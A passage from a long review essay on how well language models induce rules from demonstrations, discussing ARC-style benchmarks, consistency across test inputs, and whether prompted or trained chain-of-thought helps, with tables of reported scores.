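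A high score in the first column isn't necessarily a sign of good induction, because even a formula that marks every object is valid in any world. One of Batzoglou's examples of a robust rule, from Claude Opus 4.6, has a milder form of this defect. The default in that problem applies to objects with a certain kind of link, and the rule marks every object with such a link. It can't fail on a new world, since it exempts every object the default covers. Gemini 3 tried a more precise rule that marked only objects with exactly one such link. That rule marked 30 objects across the ten given worlds instead of 34, but failed in three of the five held-out worlds. So the held-out scores partly reflect caution, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 may not mean that it was better at finding the pattern.

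Even so, *ABD* and the ConceptARC labels both show that as models get better at making a rule fit the evidence, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from rules that do fit.

### Rules with several parts

A model is more likely to state a rule that fits only some demonstrations when the true rule has several clauses, because missing one clause is enough to contradict a demonstration. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *InductionBench* with functions that rewrite strings of letters, keeping, changing or deleting each letter depending on a few neighbouring letters. These functions belong to some of the simplest classes in the theory of string functions.

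One such function has two clauses: "a" becomes "b" after a "b", and "a" disappears after another "a". It turns "ba" into "bb" and "aa" into "a". If a model states only the first clause, its rule fits the "ba" example but not the "aa" example, because it would leave "aa" unchanged.

The benchmark largely avoids the problem that many rules fit the same examples. The prompt gives the class of function and how many letters a clause can depend on. With that information, the examples are enough to identify the function, and a known algorithm can do so efficiently. Hua and colleagues checked whether the model's clauses reproduced every example in the prompt, a property they call compatibility.

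In a hard setting, with a four-letter alphabet, three clauses and patterns up to four letters long, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini and two Llama models scored zero on compatibility. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 10%, 10% and 30% on the three classes of function. It found 63% to 73% of the true clauses, but it also added wrong ones.

This is the clearest case of partial fit in the literature covered here, but the test is unusually strict. For one of the three classes, the hard setting has roughly 680 examples per prompt, and a rule that misses even one counts as incompatible. Each setting had only ten functions, so 10% is one function. When patterns were at most two letters long, o3-mini reproduced all the examples for 70% to 100% of functions.

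When the models were given more examples, the rules they stated fit the examples less well. The extra strings contained no new information about the function, so they shouldn't have hurt a solver that had already worked it out. Repeating the same examples reduced the fit much less than adding new ones did, so prompt length wasn't the main cause. The models may have been trying to account for strings one at a time. Newer models have replaced all six that were tested, so the results are best read as a record of early 2025.

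### Demonstrations that contain errors

A correct rule can miss a demonstration if the demonstration itself is wrong. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *MIRAGE*, corrupted some of the examples and warned the models that there might be errors. The correct rule should then miss the corrupted examples, and a solver that must fit every example will end up with a worse rule.

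The models saw ten examples and had to write a Python function, which the researchers ran on ten clean test examples. The problems involved list functions, arithmetic in unusual bases, and ciphers. The ciphers included Caesar, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount, and Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on.

When three of the ten examples were corrupt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 39.9% to 26.1% on list functions and from 48.0% to 22.7% on Atbash. On Caesar, however, one corrupt example raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Caesar fell from 50.0% to 24.3%.

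Average accuracy can hide changes on individual problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 65 of 100 Atbash problems with clean examples and 65 with one corrupt example in ten. But 15 answers changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of unstable reasoning. It probably is, but the corrupt example may not have caused all the changes, since o3's answers on ConceptARC also varied between identical runs.

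When DeepSeek-R1 failed on Atbash, it still described the cipher as a shift of letters, as in the far more familiar Caesar cipher. GPT-4o often treated addition in base 7 or 9 as addition in base 8, or as ordinary addition plus a constant.

In base 7, the rule "add normally, then add 3" can look convincing because it works whenever only the last column carries. For example, 15 + 24 = 42, which is 3 more than the ordinary sum of 39. The rule fails when both columns carry, as in 45 + 46 = 124, which is 33 more than the ordinary sum of 91. A model given mostly examples of the first kind could easily settle on the rule and treat the others as errors, especially after a warning that some examples are wrong.

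### The models of late 2026

Beger and colleagues didn't label rules from newer models, and Batzoglou's tests ended in March 2026, but current scores allow a rough estimate of how often newer models state rules that don't fit the demonstrations. o3 still produced the right grid in 35% of the text tasks where its rule failed on the demonstrations. If the same were true of GPT-6.2, which scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, it would state such rules on at most 6% or 7% of the puzzles. The real figure could be lower, because models should be less likely to get the right grid by luck on harder puzzles, or higher, because a second attempt can make up for a bad first rule.

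High scores are much weaker evidence that a model found the intended rule. An unintended rule, like Claude's density rule, can give the right grid on every test input in the benchmark, and only someone who reads the rule would notice.

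## Do models apply an inferred rule correctly to new inputs?

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models on ConceptARC-100, which has ten test inputs per puzzle. Even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, was inconsistent. It got 63.48% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, so in about 70% of the puzzles it got some inputs right and others wrong.

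### How the generator builds a puzzle

Each ConceptARC-100 puzzle is a program with a layout that describes the scene, a selector that picks out certain objects or regions, and an action that changes them. For example, one layout has a hollow yellow rectangle and some red markers. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action recolours them green, the puzzle is about inside and outside. A selector for objects above a reference object produces a puzzle about above and below instead. For each concept, the generator allows only combinations of parts that keep the concept's meaning. A program can produce any number of input-output pairs, so producing ten test inputs takes little more effort than producing one.

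If every enclosed object in the demonstrations were a line, "recolour the lines" might fit them as well as "recolour the enclosed objects". The generator reduces this risk by making the demonstrations vary in relevant properties, such as shape, orientation or number. For some puzzles, it also requires every configuration in the test inputs to appear in a demonstration.

The team checked and corrected the puzzles by hand, and a second audit then judged 1,596 of the 1,600 valid, so invalid puzzles are unlikely to explain a success rate of 23%.

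### Which concepts are hard

The scores vary a lot by concept. The last column gives Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the original ConceptARC.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B, original puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 83.3% | 80.0% | 97.8% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7% | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Inside and outside | 58.0% | 61.3% | 80.0% |
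| Order | 40.3% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 44.1% | 95.6% |
| Count | 33.3% | 27.5% | 91.1% |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5% | 58.0% | 86.7% |

Both models do well when the rule depends on where objects are, and badly when it requires comparing or counting them. An "order" puzzle, for example, might require sorting objects by height or by number of cells.

Qwen3.5-27B's low score on "count" may come from drawing the result wrongly rather than from miscounting. The model got 91.1% on the original counting puzzles, which usually show the count as a separate bar. The new puzzles draw it as coloured stripes over the input grid.

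"Same and different" fell even further, by 59 points. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles no harder than the old ones overall, and suspect that some models saw the old ones in training, because those have been public since 2023.

The other six models did worse, from 45.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B down to 4.0% for Qwen3-8B. Newer training seems to matter more than size, because Qwen3.5-9B scored 32.9% and the older, larger Qwen3-32B scored 10.5%. However, Qwen3-32B also had less than half the reasoning budget.

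### What the consistency figures imply

If Qwen3.5-27B had a 63.48% chance of success on every test input and its errors were independent, it would get all ten inputs right in about 1.1% of puzzles (0.6348¹⁰) and almost never miss all ten. If it instead got every input right when it had inferred the rule and every input wrong when it hadn't, then with the same overall accuracy it would get all ten right in 63.48% of puzzles.

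| | At least one right | All ten right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors at one rate | 99.996% | 1.1% |
| Has the rule or lacks it | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

The real figures lie between the two. Random slips could produce them if some puzzles are harder than others, so they don't show that the model partly understands the rules. For example, if the model's chance of getting an input right were 97% on three tenths of the puzzles, 65% on half of them and 10% on the rest, its average would be 63.6%. It would solve at least one input in 93.0% of the puzzles and all ten in 22.8%, almost exactly as observed.

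Unintended rules could also produce roughly these numbers if the model had one for many of the puzzles and each worked on six or seven of the ten inputs.

Models have made both kinds of error before. Qwen3-32B made mistakes on long sums even when the prompt gave it the procedure, and GPT-4o did better on inputs that resembled a demonstration.

A third possibility is that the model infers different rules for different test inputs. Each input goes into a separate prompt, so the model has to work out the rule again every time and may not arrive at the same one, just as o3's stated rules varied between identical runs. Qwen3.5-27B could have found the intended rule for six inputs and a different one for the other four, and applied both correctly.

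Running each test input many times would help to separate the causes of error. A model that consistently uses an unintended rule should fail on the same inputs every time, while errors from misapplying a rule or switching rules should vary more between runs. Asking the model to state its rule with each answer would then help to tell misapplied rules from switched ones.

### Reconstructing rules from wrong answers

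In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rule behind each wrong answer grid. They started with a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They then ran each edited program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. This worked for 296 of Qwen3.5-27B's 575 wrong answers (51.5%), so about half of its errors match what a slightly different rule would produce.

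The researchers then ran the surviving programs on the demonstrations. To compare the models fairly with people, they used the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting had made errors.

| Programs that reproduce the wrong answer | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B, low effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit some demonstrations | 40.0% | 20.2% |
| Fit all demonstrations | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Fit none | about 53% | about 77% |

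Human answers to one puzzle, rather than model answers, show how a rule can fit only some of the demonstrations. The correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That program fits the first two demonstrations but fails on the third.

Rules that fit every demonstration look rare here, but the method probably undercounts them. It searches only programs close to the intended one, so it would miss a rule built on a different idea, such as Claude's rule about the second-smallest value. The last row is also hard to take literally, because a model is unlikely to have inferred a rule that fits none of the demonstrations. If a model inferred that every enclosed line should be recoloured but missed one, a program that skips that line would reproduce its answer, even though the error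 was in applying the rule.

The more accurate model's errors fit more of the evidence, as in *ABD*, where strong models' formulas usually failed only on held-out worlds.

### Three demonstrations or twenty-four

Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles. VARC has 18 million parameters and processes the grid in patches, like an image. TRM has 7 million and reuses the same two layers many times. For each puzzle, both networks learn an embedding, a list of numbers intended to encode the rule, and use it to predict the output grid without writing the rule down. VARC got 17.6% of test inputs right and TRM 7.4%. VARC solved all ten inputs in 2% of the puzzles, and TRM in 0.1%.

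The researchers then retrained VARC with 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three. On the same test inputs, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, and it solved all ten inputs in 58.3% of the puzzles. It did far better than any of the reasoning models, but those models had only three demonstrations per puzzle.

VARC's errors were concentrated in certain puzzles. It got 77.4% of the inputs right, and all ten right in 58.3% of puzzles. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every input, it would have gotten all ten right in only 7.7% of puzzles. The results are much closer to what we would expect if VARC either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it.

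Mondorf and colleagues think that three demonstrations may teach the network partial rules or shortcuts. Extra demonstrations would rule out many of these, but they also give a small network more examples of how to draw the outputs, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate drawing. Giving the reasoning models 24 demonstrations would test the explanation more cleanly, because those models don't need demonstrations to learn how to draw a grid.

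### What the models' internal activity represents

To see how a reasoning model represents a puzzle, Mondorf and colleagues recorded its internal activity at the end of the third demonstration and averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. They then measured how often a puzzle's average was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of a puzzle with a different action. They did the same for layout, selector and concept. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

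In Qwen3.5-27B's early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by layout. By layer 39, they grouped mainly by action (73.4%, compared with 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector). Comparing only puzzles with similar-looking grids lowered the figure for action by less than two points. Puzzles that move objects therefore tend to be close together, even when their rules differ widely on which objects to move.

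This evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't change the internal activity to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use these groupings at all. They also recorded the activity before the model began its chain of thought, where it may do most of its reasoning about the rule.

Still, the weak result for selectors fits LeGris and colleagues' classification of errors. In 63.7% of the Qwen3.5-27B errors that their programs could reproduce, the operation was right but some attribute was wrong, such as a colour or the property that decides which object to change. Perhaps the model identifies the operation more easily than the objects it applies to. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different puzzles, and the selector labels may be too broad to show up clearly in the model's activity.

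### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in an output grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses. Given the demonstrations, a model had to:

- write the rule as a program
- judge whether each of five new input-output pairs follows it
- invent a new pair
- repair a corrupted pair
- find an input that would produce a given output

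Each use had its own prompt. The researchers ran the test on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles they made by hand.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, output grid | ARC-AGI-1, all five uses | P-ARC, output grid | P-ARC, all five uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
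| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five tests 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time if the results were independent. Every model did better than this calculation would predict from its scores on the separate uses, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

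Cases where a model had written a correct program are more revealing, because the model had clearly found the rule at least once. The useful measure in these cases is how often the model's other answers were wrong. Beger and colleagues instead stress that when the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1, which is uninformative because a right program and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree. Pooling the counts for all five models gives these error rates for puzzles with a correct program.

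| Use | Wrong on ARC-AGI-1 | Wrong on P-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging a pair | 7% | 19% |
| Finding an input | 10% | 30% |
| Inventing a pair | 16% | 40% |

A model can write a correct program for a rule in one prompt and break the same rule in another. It may have misapplied the rule, or it may have inferred a different rule the second time.

The team also took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tested it ten more times on each, mostly with new material. It failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles. Some failures were to be expected, because a puzzle could qualify through a single lucky pass. The programs GPT-5.4 had already written also worked on 10,000 further inputs, so all the failures came from the other four tests.

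Those further inputs closely resembled the demonstrations. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on a broader set of inputs, which they left out of the main scores, accuracy fell to about 3%. In one puzzle, the demonstrations are 3×3 grids, and the position of a grey cell in each row decides the row's colour. The broader set has wider grids and divides each row into three regions. As with "second" and "middle" in the number lists, the demonstrations don't settle how the rule extends, so it would be unfair to blame the models.

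Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, which probably lowered their scores. When Claude had no thinking budget, its score for all five uses on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. The study also has no human scores on the five uses, so it's unclear how consistent a person would be.

### Rules that have to guide a series of actions

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could act on a rule in Hero's Journey, a text adventure. To defeat a guardian, the player must buy the right weapon at the armoury, travel to the guardian and fight. The guardian's class and role determine which weapon works. In one version, a ranger adds 2 to the required size and a berserker adds 1, so defeating a ranger-berserker requires a size-3 weapon. The demonstrations are records of earlier quests, mixed with four irrelevant ones. In a second family of tasks, the class and role instead determine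 extra steps, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon.

The benchmark has two measures. One scores the model's statement of the rule, from 0 for wrong to 1 for fully right. The other multiplies the share of quests completed by their efficiency, which is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts needed to try every option and t is the attempt that succeeded. With five options, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0.

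Seven people tried one version of each task. These are averages over the four tasks in each family.

| | Action score, weapons | Action score, steps | Stated rule, weapons | Stated rule, steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

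The two best models matched people at choosing weapons but did much worse when the rule changed the steps. They were also worse than people at stating the rules, even for weapons, so they sometimes chose correctly without being able to state the rule. They probably got some of these choices right by copying weapons from the demonstrations. On one task, the models' scores rose and fell with the chance that a weapon picked at random from the demonstrations would be correct.

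Zheng and colleagues also let models name the right weapon or steps instead of acting. On the tasks with extra steps, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when answering directly was 27 points higher than its action score. This gap is good evidence that the model had trouble applying the rule, because the action score gives partial credit for later attempts, while a direct answer gets only one attempt. Qwen3.5-27B did 11 points worse when answering directly, but partial credit might explain that.

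The models could write at most 512 tokens per response, which is very little for a reasoning model. Both the rules and the actions might improve considerably with a higher limit.

### The missing frontier results

Mondorf and colleagues tested open-weight models on ConceptARC-100, rather than proprietary frontier models, so that others could reproduce the results. Nobody appears to have published a frontier model's score on the benchmark since. The 23% score on ConceptARC-100 and the scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore come from different models and can't be compared directly.

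The closest substitute comes from *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), a benchmark for systems that learn over a long series of puzzles. While preparing a private test set, they ran Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort on 92 new rules, with four fresh inputs for each. It solved 360 of the 368 inputs, or 97.8%. The eight failures involved between two and eight rules, so it got all four inputs right for 91% to 98% of the rules. If errors were independent, with a 2.2% chance of failure on each input, it would solve all ten inputs on about 80% of ten-input puzzles.

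This suggests that the inconsistency is much smaller in the strongest models, though these rules may have suited Claude unusually well because agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them.

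## Does chain-of-thought improve rule induction?

In several studies from 2025, language models got worse at rule induction when they reasoned in writing before answering. But the models that solve nearly all ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are reasoning models, and more reasoning has usually helped on those puzzles.

Much of this conflict comes from mixing up prompted chain-of-thought with the kind that reasoning models learn in training. Prompted reasoning usually lowered accuracy in the 2025 tests. Trained reasoning has a better record, although it did badly on one set of games with hidden rules.

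### The loss from prompted reasoning

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 problems from nine datasets, including ARC, MiniARC, List Functions, MiniSCAN and a text version of Raven's matrices. It compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that told the model to reason first. Both prompts used the same demonstrations, which contained no worked reasoning.

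Direct answering was on average 5.1 points more accurate than chain-of-thought, at about 30% against 25%. More elaborate prompts did worse. Tree-of-Thought, which has the model imagine three experts discussing the problem, scored about 20%. The loss was larger on grids and other symbolic problems than on text. It also grew with the number of demonstrations on the two datasets where the team varied it.

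These are some of the results on MiniARC.

| Model | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.7% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Average of all 16 | 17.1% | 10.4% |

Neither method worked well. On the original ARC puzzles, the averages were 10.0% and 7.5%, so the experiment mostly compares two ways of failing.

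### Why the added text hurts

Zheng and colleagues think that a model answering directly can match the test input to the demonstrations without stating a rule, and that written reasoning interferes with this by putting more text between the demonstrations and the answer. To test this, they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. When they instead placed a model's own reasoning before the demonstrations, accuracy improved substantially but was still lower than with direct answering.

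The content of the reasoning must have hurt performance too, not just the distance, because on MiniARC filler did less damage than real reasoning, even when the filler was longer. On List Functions and MiniSCAN, models were worse at stating the rule than at applying the correct rule the researchers gave them, so the reasoning often contained a wrong rule.

In one List Functions problem, the intended rule keeps everything after the first 0, but Llama 3.1 405B stated its rule as a program that looks for numbers larger than the one after them. For the test input [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], this program gives [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model answered [53, 40, 93], which is correct. The program also fails on all three demonstrations, so running it on any one of them would have exposed the error. For example, it turns [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] into [18, 41, 89], when the output shown in the prompt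 is [41, 0, 89].

Among List Functions problems that models solved with reasoning, cases where the stated rule was wrong but the direct answer was right were 7.5 times as common as the reverse. Zheng and colleagues infer that implicit matching often produces the right answer despite bad reasoning. That is plausible, but the direct answers came from separate runs, so they show only that the model could get the answer without the rule, not that it did so when reasoning.

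The study also includes a small test of models trained to reason. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two make a fairly good comparison. On MiniARC, V3 scored 27.5% when it answered directly and 15.4% when prompted to reason, while R1 scored 28.9%. Training thus removed the loss that came with prompting but added almost nothing beyond that. R1 solved only two more puzzles than V3 did directly, and the reasoning models in the test used about 40 times as many output tokens. In early 2025 it was reasonable to conclude that such a small gain didn't justify the extra tokens.

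### Four games with hidden rules

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that models trained to reason did worse than ordinary ones. They wrote transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack that followed a mixture of normal and special rules. In chess, each of eight pieces had its own rule. A normal rule, for example, was to move any number of squares diagonally, and a special one was to move any distance in a straight line and then two squares vertically. Each piece appeared at least three times, and the model had to state the rules. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the true one.

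Most of the original pairs were badly matched. For instance, the version of DeepSeek-R1 used had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. So Jin and colleagues repeated the chess test with closer pairs. The results are averages over the six normal and six special rules.

| Model | Trained to reason | Normal rules | Special rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | No | 99% | 41% |
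| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | No | 93% | 31% |
| o3 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| o1 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Yes | 97% | 17% |

The gap on special rules is too large to be noise, but it may not measure a difference in rule induction. The judge compares a stated rule with the designer's rule, and nobody tests it against the moves, so an unintended rule counts as a failure even if it fits the whole transcript. For example, two of the published moves under the special rule above go from b1 to i3 and from b2 to e4. Both fit "land exactly two rows away", and three moves may not be enough to rule that out.

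More reasoning can produce such rules, as it did for o3 on ConceptARC. Under Jin and colleagues' scoring, o3's extra reasoning would have looked almost useless. The same could be true of the chess results, and running the stated rules on the transcripts would test this.

GPT-4o judges the rules but is also one of the models being tested, and it has the best chess score. Human raters agreed with its judgments on all 100 rules they checked, but o3 wrote all of those rules, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more lenient when it grades its own wording.

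The transcripts may also be flawed. In one published chain of thought, the model treats a move from g4 to f7 as legal for a piece that should go three squares in one direction and then one square down, but that move goes three rows up and one column left. If this is more than a mistake in the published example, some transcripts contained moves that broke their own rules, and this would most hurt the performance of a model that checked every move.

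### The errors, and prompts that reduced them

Jin and colleagues sorted the failures of three reasoning models into errors in breaking down the task, solving its parts, and summing up. In most settings, more than 80% were solving errors. The most common kind, "math overuse", made up 40% to 61% of all failures. In one case, a model reduced the rule about a straight line and two vertical squares to "any square within a distance of about 8".

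That label suits chess better than the other games. All four special rules for dice depend on prime numbers, odd and even numbers or the difference between two dice, so a model has to do some arithmetic to find them.

The team then tried three remedies: a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing rules and verifying them; a sample of careful reasoning that avoided arithmetic; and a limit of 1,000 tokens. These are the average scores on the special chess rules.

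| Model | No help | Template | Sample reasoning | Token limit | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17% | 22% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 18% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 11% | 14% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from the sample reasoning, which suggests that the models could find many of these rules once they considered the right kind of rule. But the sample reasoning also included hints, such as the sentence "There's no need for math here", which steers a model away from distance formulas. The hints were more direct in the card games, where the prompts mention prime number sequences and alternating colours, both of which appear in the special rules for Texas Hold'em. So some of the improvement came from learning what kind of rule the designers had in mind.

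The non-reasoning models didn't get these prompts, so o3's 50% can't be compared fairly with GPT-4o's 41%. GPT-4o did get a plain instruction to think step by step, but its average on special rules didn't change. Prompted reasoning had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where it could produce the required output by matching. Matching is of little use in the chess test, where the model had to state a rule.

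In a side experiment, o3 solved only 9 of 20 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, without help, and 13 with all three remedies. That baseline score is surprisingly low for a model known for mathematics, so something in the set-up may have held the reasoning models back.

### Does error have to grow with length?

Jin and colleagues also offer a formal argument that reasoning for too long must do harm. They represent the right answer as a point y and the model's belief after k steps as a point m_k. Each step yields some evidence,

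g_k = α(y − m_{k−1}) + ε_k,

where α measures how well the model's question was aimed at its remaining error, and ε_k is random noise. The model then moves its belief by a fraction γ of that evidence, so that m_k = m_{k−1} + γg_k. Writing e_k for the error m_k − y gives

e_k = (1 − γα)e_{k−1} + γε_k.

Each reasoning step reduces the existing error if its question is well targeted, but also adds a little new error. Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected squared error always falls at first and then rises, which would mean that every problem has a single best length of reasoning.

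That doesn't follow. If α and γ stay constant, the expected squared error E_k obeys

E_k = rE_{k−1} + s,

where r = (1 − γα)² and s is the noise added at each step. Subtracting one step from the next gives E_{k+1} − E_k = r(E_k − E_{k−1}). Since r is positive, the error can't change direction. It either falls towards a fixed level or rises, and it never does one after the other. The proof goes wrong by treating old noise as permanent, when the factor that shrinks the initial error shrinks earlier noise too.

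Here is the formula with γ = 0.5 and s = 16.

| Starting error | α | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.8 | 52 | 34.7 | 28.5 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 25 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 160 | 246 | 371 | Grows without limit |

The error can still fall and then rise if the model gives later steps more weight than earlier ones, but the argument doesn't show that it must.

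In the second row, the first guess is already more accurate than noisy reasoning can achieve, so reasoning makes it worse. Zheng and colleagues' results resemble this case, with a fairly good implicit guess and poor explicit reasoning. In the third row, the questions are misdirected and every step makes the guess worse, much as when a model keeps calculating distances on a chessboard.

In newer theoretical work, the effect of chain-of-thought depends on training. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a simple model that infers the weights of a linear function from examples, a numerical kind of rule induction. The model refines its estimate repeatedly. More varied training problems make this process stable, and more examples in the prompt make the error shrink faster. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models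 to Reason?*, use a similar set-up and separate how errors accumulate from how they are amplified. They find that when the training prompts are short, training on more chain-of-thought can make long reasoning worse before it makes it stable.

### Chains that check themselves

All of these theories describe a belief that moves gradually towards the truth, but candidate rules don't change that way. Small adjustments to "take the maximum" bring it no closer to "take the middle element", and a solver that finds a contradiction can discard its rule and start again. Jin and colleagues' formula has no step in which the model tests its belief against the demonstrations.

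Adding a check changes the result. Suppose a model proposes the right rule 10% of the time, and its own check accepts 90% of right rules and 5% of wrong ones. Then 9% of all proposals are right and accepted, and 4.5% are wrong and accepted, so two thirds of the accepted rules are right. If the check accepts only 1% of wrong rules, the share rises to 91%. Neither share depends on whether the model accepts its second proposal or its fiftieth, so a longer chain means more rejected rules but doesn't make the accepted rule less reliable.

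*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that when a verifier must approve each step of reasoning, the chance of ending with a wrong chain is no greater than the chance that the verifier accepts a step it should reject.

So a chain of thought that includes checking need not accumulate error, but this depends on how well the check catches wrong rules. An unintended rule that fits every demonstration will always pass. The calculation also assumes that each proposal is a fresh attempt, whereas GPT-4 tended to patch its previous rule. A model that misapplies rules will also make mistakes while checking, as GPT-4 did on MiniSCAN.

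Reasoning models check their work a lot, but it is less clear how much this helps. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four such models spent most of their reasoning on verification and revision. More than 90% of the revisions did not change whether the answer was correct. Confirming a right answer has some value, but the revisions rarely corrected a wrong one.

Tests with known rules suggest that errors build up over long chains, but slowly. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 failed as soon as a problem needed more than one inference. A 2025 version of R1 kept its error rate below 1%, though the rate rose with depth. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of up to 128 steps and found that length caused no early failure. At 128 steps, some reasoning models became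 less accurate, including a small version of R1 that fell to 70%, while two non-reasoning models stayed at 100%.

### Prompted and trained reasoning in one model

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest comparison of prompting with training. It uses problems in which a hidden rule links images to answers. In one type of problem, the model has to work out an arithmetic operation from pictures and their results.

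The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that can read images. To produce training data, they replaced the images with captions and had a larger reasoning model solve the problems in text. They kept only the reasoning chains that reached the right answer and followed the right rule. They trained the small model on these chains, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format.

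The table shows average accuracy on the two benchmarks they used.

| Version of the model | VL-ICL | TrueMICL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, direct answer | 59.9% | 32.8% |
| Untrained, prompted to think | 20.3% | 26.6% |
| Untrained, told to induce and apply a rule | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Trained on direct answers | 74.9% | 35.3% |
| Trained to reason, reinforcement learning only | 76.6% | 54.1% |
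| Trained to reason, full method | 78.5% | 61.9% |

Prompting the model to reason cut its accuracy on VL-ICL to a third of what it achieved by answering directly. After training, reasoning was the best method on both benchmarks. V3 and R1 showed the same pattern, but here the prompted and trained reasoning came from one model. Because the model is small, it may also have had trouble with the prompted answer format, which would exaggerate the loss from prompting.

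The fourth row is a control that trains on direct answers alone. On VL-ICL, it brought most of the improvement, so practice mattered more than reasoning. Reasoning made a large difference when the rule required calculation. On problems with a hidden arithmetic operation, the full method scored 93.1%, compared with 75.0% for training on direct answers. Training on direct answers scored higher when the model had to judge whether two images matched, with 84.8% compared with 76.2% for the full method. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) likewise found that chain-of-thought did little for purely perceptual tasks and sometimes made them harder.

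Li and colleagues also gave a larger language model the true rule and each chain of thought, and had it judge whether the chain applied the rule correctly. Across four models, those whose reasoning followed the rule more often also gave more right answers. They take this as evidence that inducing better rules produces better answers.

This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four models, and a generally stronger model would do better on both measures anyway. The judge model had also filtered the training data, so the trained model had learned from reasoning the judge had already accepted. Comparing problems where a single model's reasoning followed the rule with problems where it didn't would be stronger evidence.

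### What would reconcile the findings

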